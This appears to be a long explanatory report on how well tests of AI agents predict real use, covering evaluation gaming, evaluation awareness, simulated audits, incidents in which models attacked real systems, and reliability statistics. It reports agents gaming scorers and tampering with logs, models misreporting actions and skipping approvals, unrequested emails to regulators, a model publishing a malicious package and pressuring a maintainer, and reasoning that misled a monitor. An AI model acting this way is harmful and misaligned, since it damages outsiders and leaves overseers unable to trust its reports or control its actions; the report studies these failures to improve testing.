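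The copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong includes the reasoning of one agent that refused to join in because it considered another agent's actions malicious. A reader there criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms on the investigators. The three investigators had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they said that a note marked any removal important to their conclusions.

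The incident shows that an agent can treat the scorer as part of the problem to solve, and that doing so may cause damage well beyond a false result. We can't use it to estimate how often a returns agent would attack an outside company, because these agents had hacking skills, weaker safeguards than usual and an assignment to break into things.

### Isolation, review and instructions

Testers can remove many opportunities to cheat. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it lets agents install software but visit only approved websites. Builders can also delete project histories. When Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, where many benchmark answers were available, the models' performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST.

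But agents also use the internet for good reasons, such as reading documentation, so an offline test may understate what they can do at work. Isolation can also fail, as it did at OpenAI. Passing even a perfectly isolated test shows only that an agent can do the task when it has no chance to cheat. The shopkeeper's returns system may contain a record that the agent can mark "refunded" without sending the money. To find out whether the agent would do that, a tester has to leave a similar loophole in the mock.

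Reading transcripts can reveal gaming that isolation did not prevent. Language models make this practical, and CAISI found them more reliable when they had a copy of the intended solution. They still miss some cheating, however, and Dreadnode added its second program because the judge model had overlooked it in transcripts of more than 100 messages.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is even less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Reviewers also need a complete record, and an agent that tampers with logs could leave them without one.

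Better detection can create a further problem if developers train models against it. Mazeika, a co-author of CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, since evasion can be the most efficient way to earn the reward. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models appear to cheat much less, testers will have to work out whether they do cheat less or only hide it better.

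Clear instructions are the easiest remedy. In at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs from a test of known software weaknesses, the agent passed by crashing the target server instead of using the weakness named in the task. CAISI now specifies in its instructions that this counts as a failure. It also permits agents to inspect the target's source code, which the old rules had seemed to forbid even though human researchers do it routinely.

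In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" reduced GPT-6 Astra's score from 47.4% to 2.8%, but reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. When Gemini was told to do its own work, its score was 79.6%, slightly above its original score. A tester can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

Including a warning against cheating in every test also changes what the test measures, because the results then apply to agents that receive the same warning at work. A shopkeeper can easily copy the warning into the agent's instructions, but will find it harder to list every way to make an unfinished return look finished.

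## Can the agent tell a test from real use, and does it act differently?

The shopkeeper's fourth assumption was that the agent would behave at the returns desk as it did in the test. An agent that recognises a test might behave better than it would at work, like a driver who slows down for a speed camera, and so look safer than it is. It might also behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt, and so look more dangerous than it is.

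The worry about evaluation awareness combines three claims that need separate evidence: that a model can tell a test from real use when asked, that it recognizes tests without being asked, and that this recognition changes how it acts. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while it handles a refund, and even if it does, it may act the same way.

### How a simulated audit works

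Much of the evidence comes from Petri, the tool AISI used for its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra. A Petri audit uses three language models. The first, the auditor, receives a short brief on what to look for, such as whether a coding agent will copy itself to another computer if given the chance. The auditor creates a scenario to fit the brief, writes the user's messages, and writes the results of tool calls made by the second model, the target. When the target calls a tool to open a file, for example, the auditor makes up the file's contents.

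The third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on several scales, including how worrying the target's behaviour was and whether the target said it suspected a test. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, so one audit may have several branches.

An audit like this is quick to set up and puts no real system at risk. But another language model writes everything the target reads, and simulated tools and users have faults that a target may notice.

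### Recognising an audit on request

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured how well four models could recognise such audits. They gave a separate copy of the target two complete transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. The real ones came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The result is the realism win rate:

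realism win rate = pairs in which the audit ranks as more realistic / all pairs.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly chose real use over the audit in 90% of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 98%, and GPT-5.5 in 99%. A model that could not tell them apart would be right about half the time.

The subject matter explains part of this success, since real users rarely give an agent a chance to sabotage a competitor. To remove that clue, Ahlqvist and colleagues started some audits with the first message from each of 50 real coding sessions and compared each re-creation with the original. Even with the best single technique for improving realism, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%, so something in the simulated environment must also have revealed that the audits were tests.

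The ranking test probably gives something close to an upper limit on how often a model notices a test, because during an ordinary run the model has no second transcript for comparison, hasn't been asked to judge realism, and hasn't seen how the conversation ends. Spoken suspicion gives a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, a point for which Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of audits, and Kissane and colleagues, who found that models rated audits as less realistic than paired real transcripts 95% of the time. If both results applied to one model, its true rate of recognition could lie almost anywhere between them.

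The lower limit is also uncertain. In an additional experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 voiced more suspicion than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7, yet it ranked the audit as more realistic in 66% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Some of its suspicion may have been habit rather than recognition of the test. To find out, a tester would need to know how often the same model voices suspicion of real users.

### Making each step more realistic

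Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make the audits harder to recognise by refining each of the auditor's messages and tool replies before the target saw it. A copy of the target criticises the auditor's draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor then rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version that seems more genuine. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts at each step and put each through two rounds of this process. The four resulting versions then competed in a knockout contest.

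| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate, refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Refinement helped with every model, but Opus 4.8 could still pick out the audit 93% of the time. Some refined audits, especially those for GPT-5.5, strayed from their brief, but the gains remained in the audits that followed it.

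The suspicion that models voiced changed much more than their ability to recognise a test. In a separate experiment with 11 rounds of refinement, Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%. It could still identify the audit in 89% of pairs, so a tester who measured only voiced suspicion would have wrongly thought the problem was almost solved.

Using the target as critic has a drawback, because a deceptive model could help design a test that it would recognise. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

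A second technique, DISH, runs the target inside real agent software such as Claude Code, so that its standing instructions and tool descriptions match those it would have in real use. In coding audits, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining DISH with refinement gave the highest win rate for every model, though for GPT-5.5 that was still only 9%.

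Testers can also make a test realistic by starting from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took the openings of real conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, the models then showed awareness of a test about as often as in ordinary traffic. This method works well for situations users have already been in, but testers still have to invent dangerous situations that have not come up.

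### Different audits, different misconduct

The refined audits still drew out bad behaviour, but it differed from the behaviour in the unrefined audits. The judges' score for worrying conduct rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5.

In many of the ordinary audits, the simulated user announced a harmful purpose and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In the refined ones, a believable colleague placed the harmful step inside routine work or led up to it gradually. Sonnet often went along with it, even after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped required approvals. Both models also abandoned a sound assessment when a sympathetic user pushed back once.

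Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, had been bluntly told to drop the matter, and could not reach anyone for advice. These conditions never occurred together in the refined audits, where GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

These results can't show that three of the models had been hiding bad behaviour until the tests were better disguised, because refinement also made the audits longer, more gradual and less blatant for all four targets. A model that refuses an obviously harmful request but accepts a subtly harmful one may simply be worse at spotting subtle harm. Similarly, when Lindner and colleagues (also cited by Ahlqvist and colleagues) made tests of Gemini agents more realistic and removed nudges to misbehave, measured sabotage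 fell almost to zero, but either change could have caused the drop.

Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models "rarely appear to game the evaluations", meaning that they seldom seem to behave well just for the auditor. (Models do often cheat to pass a check, but that is a different behaviour.) They therefore advise testers who want to elicit as much misconduct as possible to run longer audits. At a similar cost to refinement, they let the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30, and the worst branch of these audits contained more worrying behaviour than the refined audits did. Realism will matter more if models begin to game audits.

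The remark is an impression rather than a measurement. A model that hid its behaviour well would also appear not to be gaming the test.

### Real systems that were supposed to be mocks

To find out whether a model's belief about its surroundings changes what it does, a tester has to change the belief and keep everything else the same. Anthropic did this after some of its tests went wrong and the models attacked real systems.

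Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports on a review of 141,006 runs. The models were working on hacking exercises like those in Cybench. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises for these runs. In its prompts, Anthropic wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and did not tell them which systems were out of bounds. In a statement carried by Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular called for more carefully controlled test environments and promised a white paper.

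In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the simulation, and it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew its account of what the models had believed because it had relied too heavily on what they wrote in their reasoning. Closer study also showed that the models had not all believed the same thing about their surroundings.

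In an exercise against a fictional company with nearly the same name as an actual business, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real. In four runs, it found the actual business and attacked it, reaching user records. When Anthropic later inserted questions into the transcript, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that Opus had authorisation. It seems to have assumed that the organisers had arranged access, because the site was reachable and the name matched. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not allowed.

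The model in the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, treated the outside machines as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. It had accidentally made its intended target unreachable and had tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work.

An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was a sealed replica. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models respond better. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

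### What Claude Mythos 5 took its surroundings to be

The case of Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to interpret. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and fifteen outside systems ran it. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but it later concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

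Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool reply from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the replies came from real systems. During the run, the model had described 72% of the replies as part of the simulation. It had clearly labelled a reply as a sign of the real internet only three times, after about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The comparison with copies of the model probably overstates this bias, because Anthropic's prompt had told the original model that it had no internet access, while the copies saw each reply without that assurance. A person whose employer had promised that everything was a mock would also dismiss some odd details. But Mythos 5 never systematically tested its conclusion that the environment was a mock, and it even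 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. A human tester would probably have stopped to ask whether this was still an exercise.

The model's answers don't establish what it believed. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems, but almost none did by the time it published. Its answers also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as private (27%, against 13%). Tools that try to read concepts from a model's internal activity found hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic treats these as weak evidence.

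Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation could also have misled a monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor, based on a language model, that looks for reckless behaviour in transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in this run, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

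### Changing the evidence and replaying the run

Anthropic then edited parts of three transcripts and let the models continue from there. This comes closer to testing the third claim than comparing different audits does, because most of what the model reads stays the same.

| Model | Change to the transcript | What happened in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | No clear change in how often it acted out of bounds |
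| Claude Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Research model | An invented company in place of the real one | It never backed off, compared with 5.5% before |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It always backed off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | It acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
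| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It did so in 23%, mostly by only reading pages or data |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never did so |

An agent's beliefs about its surroundings therefore affect its behaviour, but a change in belief does not always change what it does. At one decision point, the technical signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, yet it still acted out of bounds about 45% of the time, as before. It stopped only when the evidence left no other explanation. Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, but doubt about whether it had permission did.

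A weakness of the replays is that each begins with a long record of the model already pursuing its attack. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came after the reminder. A model that met the same evidence at the start of a task might therefore respond quite differently.

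### A test on the open internet

In AISI's incident, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that agents needed to download tools and that the institute wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. The institute also had the developers' protective filters switched off. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test.

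Seventeen of these actions came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of Sol's 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

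AISI describes its evidence about what the agent thought was happening as "a mixed picture". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning from the technical report: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." GitHub is the public website that hosts the project. Yet the agent appears to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. According to extracts published by Willison (2026), the agent found the project through a keyword search and apparently mistook it for part of the task.

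So the agent may have been right that it was in a test and that the website was real, but still wrong about the people. Measuring only whether a model thinks it is in a test would miss this error. For predicting harm, it matters more whether the model thinks its actions have consequences and whether it thinks it has permission. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about permission.

Willison, a software developer, found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had left internet access open and the filters off. AISI accepts that its choices contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. But agents also exceeded those limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

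### Would newer models do the same?

Anthropic had no warning of any of this from its tests before release. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's limits. It has since built one, using an internal version of Petri, and run each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

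In every run with severe harm, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The two newer models caused severe harm only after stating that the environment was a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to act harmfully when they reached it.

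This time the models were right that they were in a simulation. They could be careless only when nobody can get hurt, in which case the 31% and 33% rates overstate the danger. They could also be convincing themselves that they are in a simulation when a task is otherwise impossible, as Mythos 5 appears to have done on the real internet. Anthropic can't tell which explanation is correct from the simulated runs alone, and it notes that unconvincing messages from the auditor give a model good reason to doubt them. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce.

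Making mocks more realistic solves only part of this problem. If an agent can't tell a mock from the real thing, it can also mistake real use for a test, and an agent with a reason to carry on can choose whichever explanation is more convenient. Clear limits work better than clues about whether the environment is real. When Anthropic allowed the research model to end a broken task without penalty, the model ended it in every replay within four steps of losing its target.

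The timing of those limits also matters for the shopkeeper. A rule the agent reads once, at the start of a long conversation, may have lost much of its effect by the time the agent issues a refund. The software could repeat the rule just before each refund, since the reminders to Mythos 5 worked best when they came right before the action.

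## How far test results can support a claim about real use

Suppose an agent has handled 300 test returns without a failure, and the shopkeeper has no reason to doubt the check, the mock or the agent's conduct. The agent could still fail occasionally, because a rare fault may not show up in 300 runs. Statistics can give an upper bound on how common such a fault is likely to be, but that bound applies to real customers only under certain conditions.

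### What 300 clean runs show

If an agent fails in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

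*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent completes *n* test runs without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For 300 clean runs, that limit is about 1%, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is better for small samples. With that formula, 20 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

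Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote about the rule of three for surgeons who were reporting no deaths in keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 30 of these operations without a death could still have a true death rate of nearly 10% and have been lucky.

Testers can also use the rule to decide how many runs they need. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of the ways agents connect to networks, plans a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim that the agent does damage less than 1% of the time. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

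The limit is valid only if the tester does not keep repeating the test until the agent passes every run. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs in a row. If a developer makes ten small changes that don't affect the failure rate and repeats the 300 runs after each one, the chance that the agent passes all 300 at least once is about 40%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which at least prevents the developer from lowering the standard afterwards. The developer should also report every round of testing.

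Some statisticians object to using the limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it ignores what people already know, and that a cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the shop's staff make mistakes in 0.5% of returns. A shopkeeper who treats the agent's 1% limit as its expected failure rate would reject the agent, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff and the limit is high only because the test was short. This is a good reason not to use the limit as a forecast. But what people know about a new agent mostly comes from older versions and other tests, and they may reasonably disagree about how relevant those are. It therefore makes sense to publish the limit along with any estimate that uses such knowledge.

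### Conditions nobody tested

The rule treats the 300 runs as a random sample of the work the agent will do. Suppose instead that they cover only 95% of it. The other 5% consists of cases nobody tested, such as returns of items bought with a gift card, and nothing is known about how the agent handles them. It might fail every time, so the limit on its overall failure rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.95%,

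or about 6%. Ten times as many clean runs on the same kinds of return would only reduce this to about 5.1%. To do better, the tester has to include the missing cases, or the shop has to send them to a person.

Repeating tasks measures an agent's consistency, but estimating how well it handles new requests requires more tasks. If a tester runs each of 30 tasks ten times, and the agent either always passes or always fails a given task, the 300 runs provide information about only 30 tasks. Even if the agent passes all 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of tasks it fails is about 10%.

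Data left over from earlier runs also makes test runs less independent. Zhu and colleagues include this problem in their checklist and cite a flaw in KernelBench that left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where agents could read them.

The limit for a group of customers depends on how many runs represent that group. If only 30 of the shop's 300 clean runs had customers who speak African American Vernacular English, the limit for those customers is about 10%, even though the overall limit is 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this use of the rule in drug safety, such as for patients of a particular age.

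A clean record is also weaker evidence if the check misses failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before relying on a report of none. If a check catches a random half of the agent's failures, 300 passes support an upper limit of 2% on the failure rate, rather than 1%. If the check can never detect a certain kind of failure, no number of passes can set an upper limit on the rate of that kind.

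### From one success to many

A shop needs its agent to succeed repeatedly, which Yao and colleagues measure with pass^*k*, the chance that *k* runs of a task all succeed. Suppose an agent passes a task in 18 of 20 runs, a success rate of 90%. The estimated chance of four successes in a row is

C(18, 4) / C(20, 4) = 3,060 / 4,845 ≈ 63%.

Raising 90% to the fourth power gives 66%. When the 90% is estimated from a small number of runs, this calculation gives a result that is slightly too high on average. The combination formula corrects for this by counting only groups of four different runs.

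An agent's pass^4 is the chance that it succeeds on all four attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. An agent with a 90% average success rate has a pass^4 of 90% if it always fails the same tenth of the tasks, but about 66% if it has a 10% chance of failing each task on every attempt. The first agent is easier to use because the business can identify the tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

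Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld's desktop tasks. They also rewrote the instructions to state what the checking script required, and ran the tasks again:

| Model | One run | All three runs | All three runs, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
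| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Over ten runs, the GPT-5 agent passed about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. Part of this inconsistency came from vague instructions, which an agent could reasonably interpret in different ways. Real customers also give vague instructions, so the lower figure may be a better guide to ordinary use. When the researchers tried removing the randomness from the models' word choice, two agents became more consistent and a third became less so. All three still passed fewer tasks in every one of three runs than in a single run.

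Other tests, including Microsoft's ThinkingBox tasks, show similar drops. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 24 had at least one pass, but only 12 of those succeeded every time. The average score hardly changed on repetition because improvements on some tasks offset declines on others. An agent's leaderboard rank can therefore be stable even if nobody can predict which of its passes will repeat.

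Some recent agents are consistent on particular kinds of work. On tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra passed all three attempts at every task it passed at least once. But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compared 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose. They measure the severity of failures separately, because pass^*k* counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted database as equally bad.

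When testing a dangerous task, the tester hopes the agent will fail every time, but still has to work out how likely it is to succeed if it can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that this depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. In their example, a dangerous task has four stages, and the agent fails all ten tests of each stage. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support this claim for at least 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps each stage it has completed, the same results support the claim for only ten such attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than in the test, which the test can't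 confirm.

### Do mock scores forecast field results?

Researchers can directly check how well a mock predicts performance in real use. They can test several agents in the mock, record a predicted success rate for each, deploy the agents, and compare the predictions with the actual success rates. If the mock's scores predict the later results, it has predictive validity.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes ranking agents by how well their scores predict their rank on new tests, though it acknowledges that parts of the proposal are still untested. If the new tests were also mocks, even accurate predictions would not establish that an agent succeeds in real use.

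*Screen Before You Serve* reports a comparison by the bank Nubank of real and simulated customer conversations, using four versions of an agent that handled questions about card delivery. For each version, a judge model graded 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, with one model playing the customer and another the tools, put the version that did best with real customers in last place. A mock can therefore be misleading even if its conversations look plausible.

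The correlation between the simulated and real scores was 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The same correlation across eight versions would be much better evidence, since chance would produce one at least that strong only about 4% of the time. The same judge model also produced both sets of scores, so neither set reflects failures that the judge could not detect.

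Nubank then used the simulation to develop a broader agent, and compared it with the old one on real customers. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points, and satisfaction rose sharply. This is good evidence that the simulation helped developers make a better product. It doesn't show whether the versions that did badly in the simulation would also have done badly with customers, because Nubank never released them. To find out, Nubank would have to release some of them, perhaps for requests where a mistake does little harm.

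### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested forecasts on a much larger scale by replaying the openings of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new models' replies and compared these rates with those measured after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real results, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

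Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecast can have a high correlation just by separating the common kinds from the rare ones. For GPT-5.4, the replay was not significantly better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful for rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

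The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of this error came from differences between the replay software and the live system, so choosing more recent conversations would not have prevented it. When the researchers removed the effect of such differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

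Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and records that may have changed since. In a separate study of coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to pick out the real run, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these resources. If the judge couldn't tell the runs apart, it would choose the simulated one about 50% of the time. But the judge was a language model, and a fault it missed might still affect the agent.

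These studies don't settle whether mock scores can predict how often an agent will complete its tasks. Williams and colleagues predicted misbehaviour, not task completion, and Nubank compared only four versions. A convincing study would follow more agents, include some that did badly in the mock environment, and have people check the real outcomes. Few companies may be able to run one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that teams had evaluated 75% of the deployed agents in its case studies without a fixed set of test tasks, so they had no mock scores to compare with real results.

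### Moving to real use in stages

Until such studies exist, a company can gather its own evidence by gradually giving the agent more contact with real systems and customers. A mock environment is the place to start because mistakes there do little harm. Nubank could generate 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and its tests caught a server configuration that could not parse the model's tool calls.

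Next, the shop can run a separate copy of its real order software with invented customers and no connection to its bank. This lets it test delays, lasting changes to records and the behaviour of the systems behind the tools, all of which Nubank's mock left untested.

The agent can then work beside the staff without affecting anyone, which is often called shadow running. It receives real requests and proposes an action, but a member of staff decides what to do without seeing the proposal. Someone later compares the proposal with the decision and investigates any differences, since the staff member may have been wrong. This is the first stage to draw its cases from real demand, so it can reveal cases that nobody thought to test, such as gift-card returns. But the customer is replying to a person, so if the agent would have asked a confusing question, nobody finds out how the customer would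 have reacted.

A limited release tests how the agent performs in real use. The shop might let the agent handle a small share of returns, restrict it to actions that staff can reverse, and require approval for large refunds. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to choose how much human oversight to use. The company sets a reliability target, finds the cheapest arrangement that meets it, and checks that choice against evidence it didn't use to make it. The result applies to the agent and its supervisors together, so the company can't expect the same reliability without the supervisors.

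Monitoring has to continue after full release because the work and the agent both change. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Good results in the first month are therefore weak evidence about later months. Some earlier tests also need repeating when the model is replaced or its instructions are rewritten.

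CAISI's advice on attacks and cheating is useful at several of these stages. Four AISI researchers helped write Zhu and colleagues' checklist, though it is not official guidance. The checklist recommends that testers investigate odd patterns in trial runs, such as an agent failing only the easy tasks, which may mean the test is broken, or passing only the hard ones, which may mean the agent found a shortcut.

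### Exposing real customers

A limited release still exposes people to failures that no test has found, and most of them have not agreed to take part in an experiment. Nubank's researchers give this risk as a reason to use simulation first, since failures in live trials can make customers lose trust in a company. Releasing an agent in stages reduces the risk but can't remove it, because some failures only happen with real customers.

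Supporters reply that a company can limit the harm even when it doesn't know the failure rate. If a shop limits its agent to 100 returns and $50 per refund, it can lose at most $5,000 in refunds, even if every one is wrong. The software has to enforce both limits, because the agent might not follow an instruction. The shop can also tell customers they are dealing with an agent, offer them a person instead, and stop the trial at the first serious failure. A full release would expose far more people to the same faults.

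This reply works well for refunds, which staff can correct. It works less well if the agent reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, because nobody can undo that and a limit on refunds wouldn't prevent it. The shop would have to keep addresses out of the agent's reach during the trial, so the trial couldn't show whether the agent would have protected them.

No practical amount of testing can show that the most serious failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with test flights alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers therefore also analyse how the parts of a system can fail and design it to limit the consequences. A company whose agent could cause irreversible harm needs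 the same kind of evidence about the software around the agent before any customer uses it.
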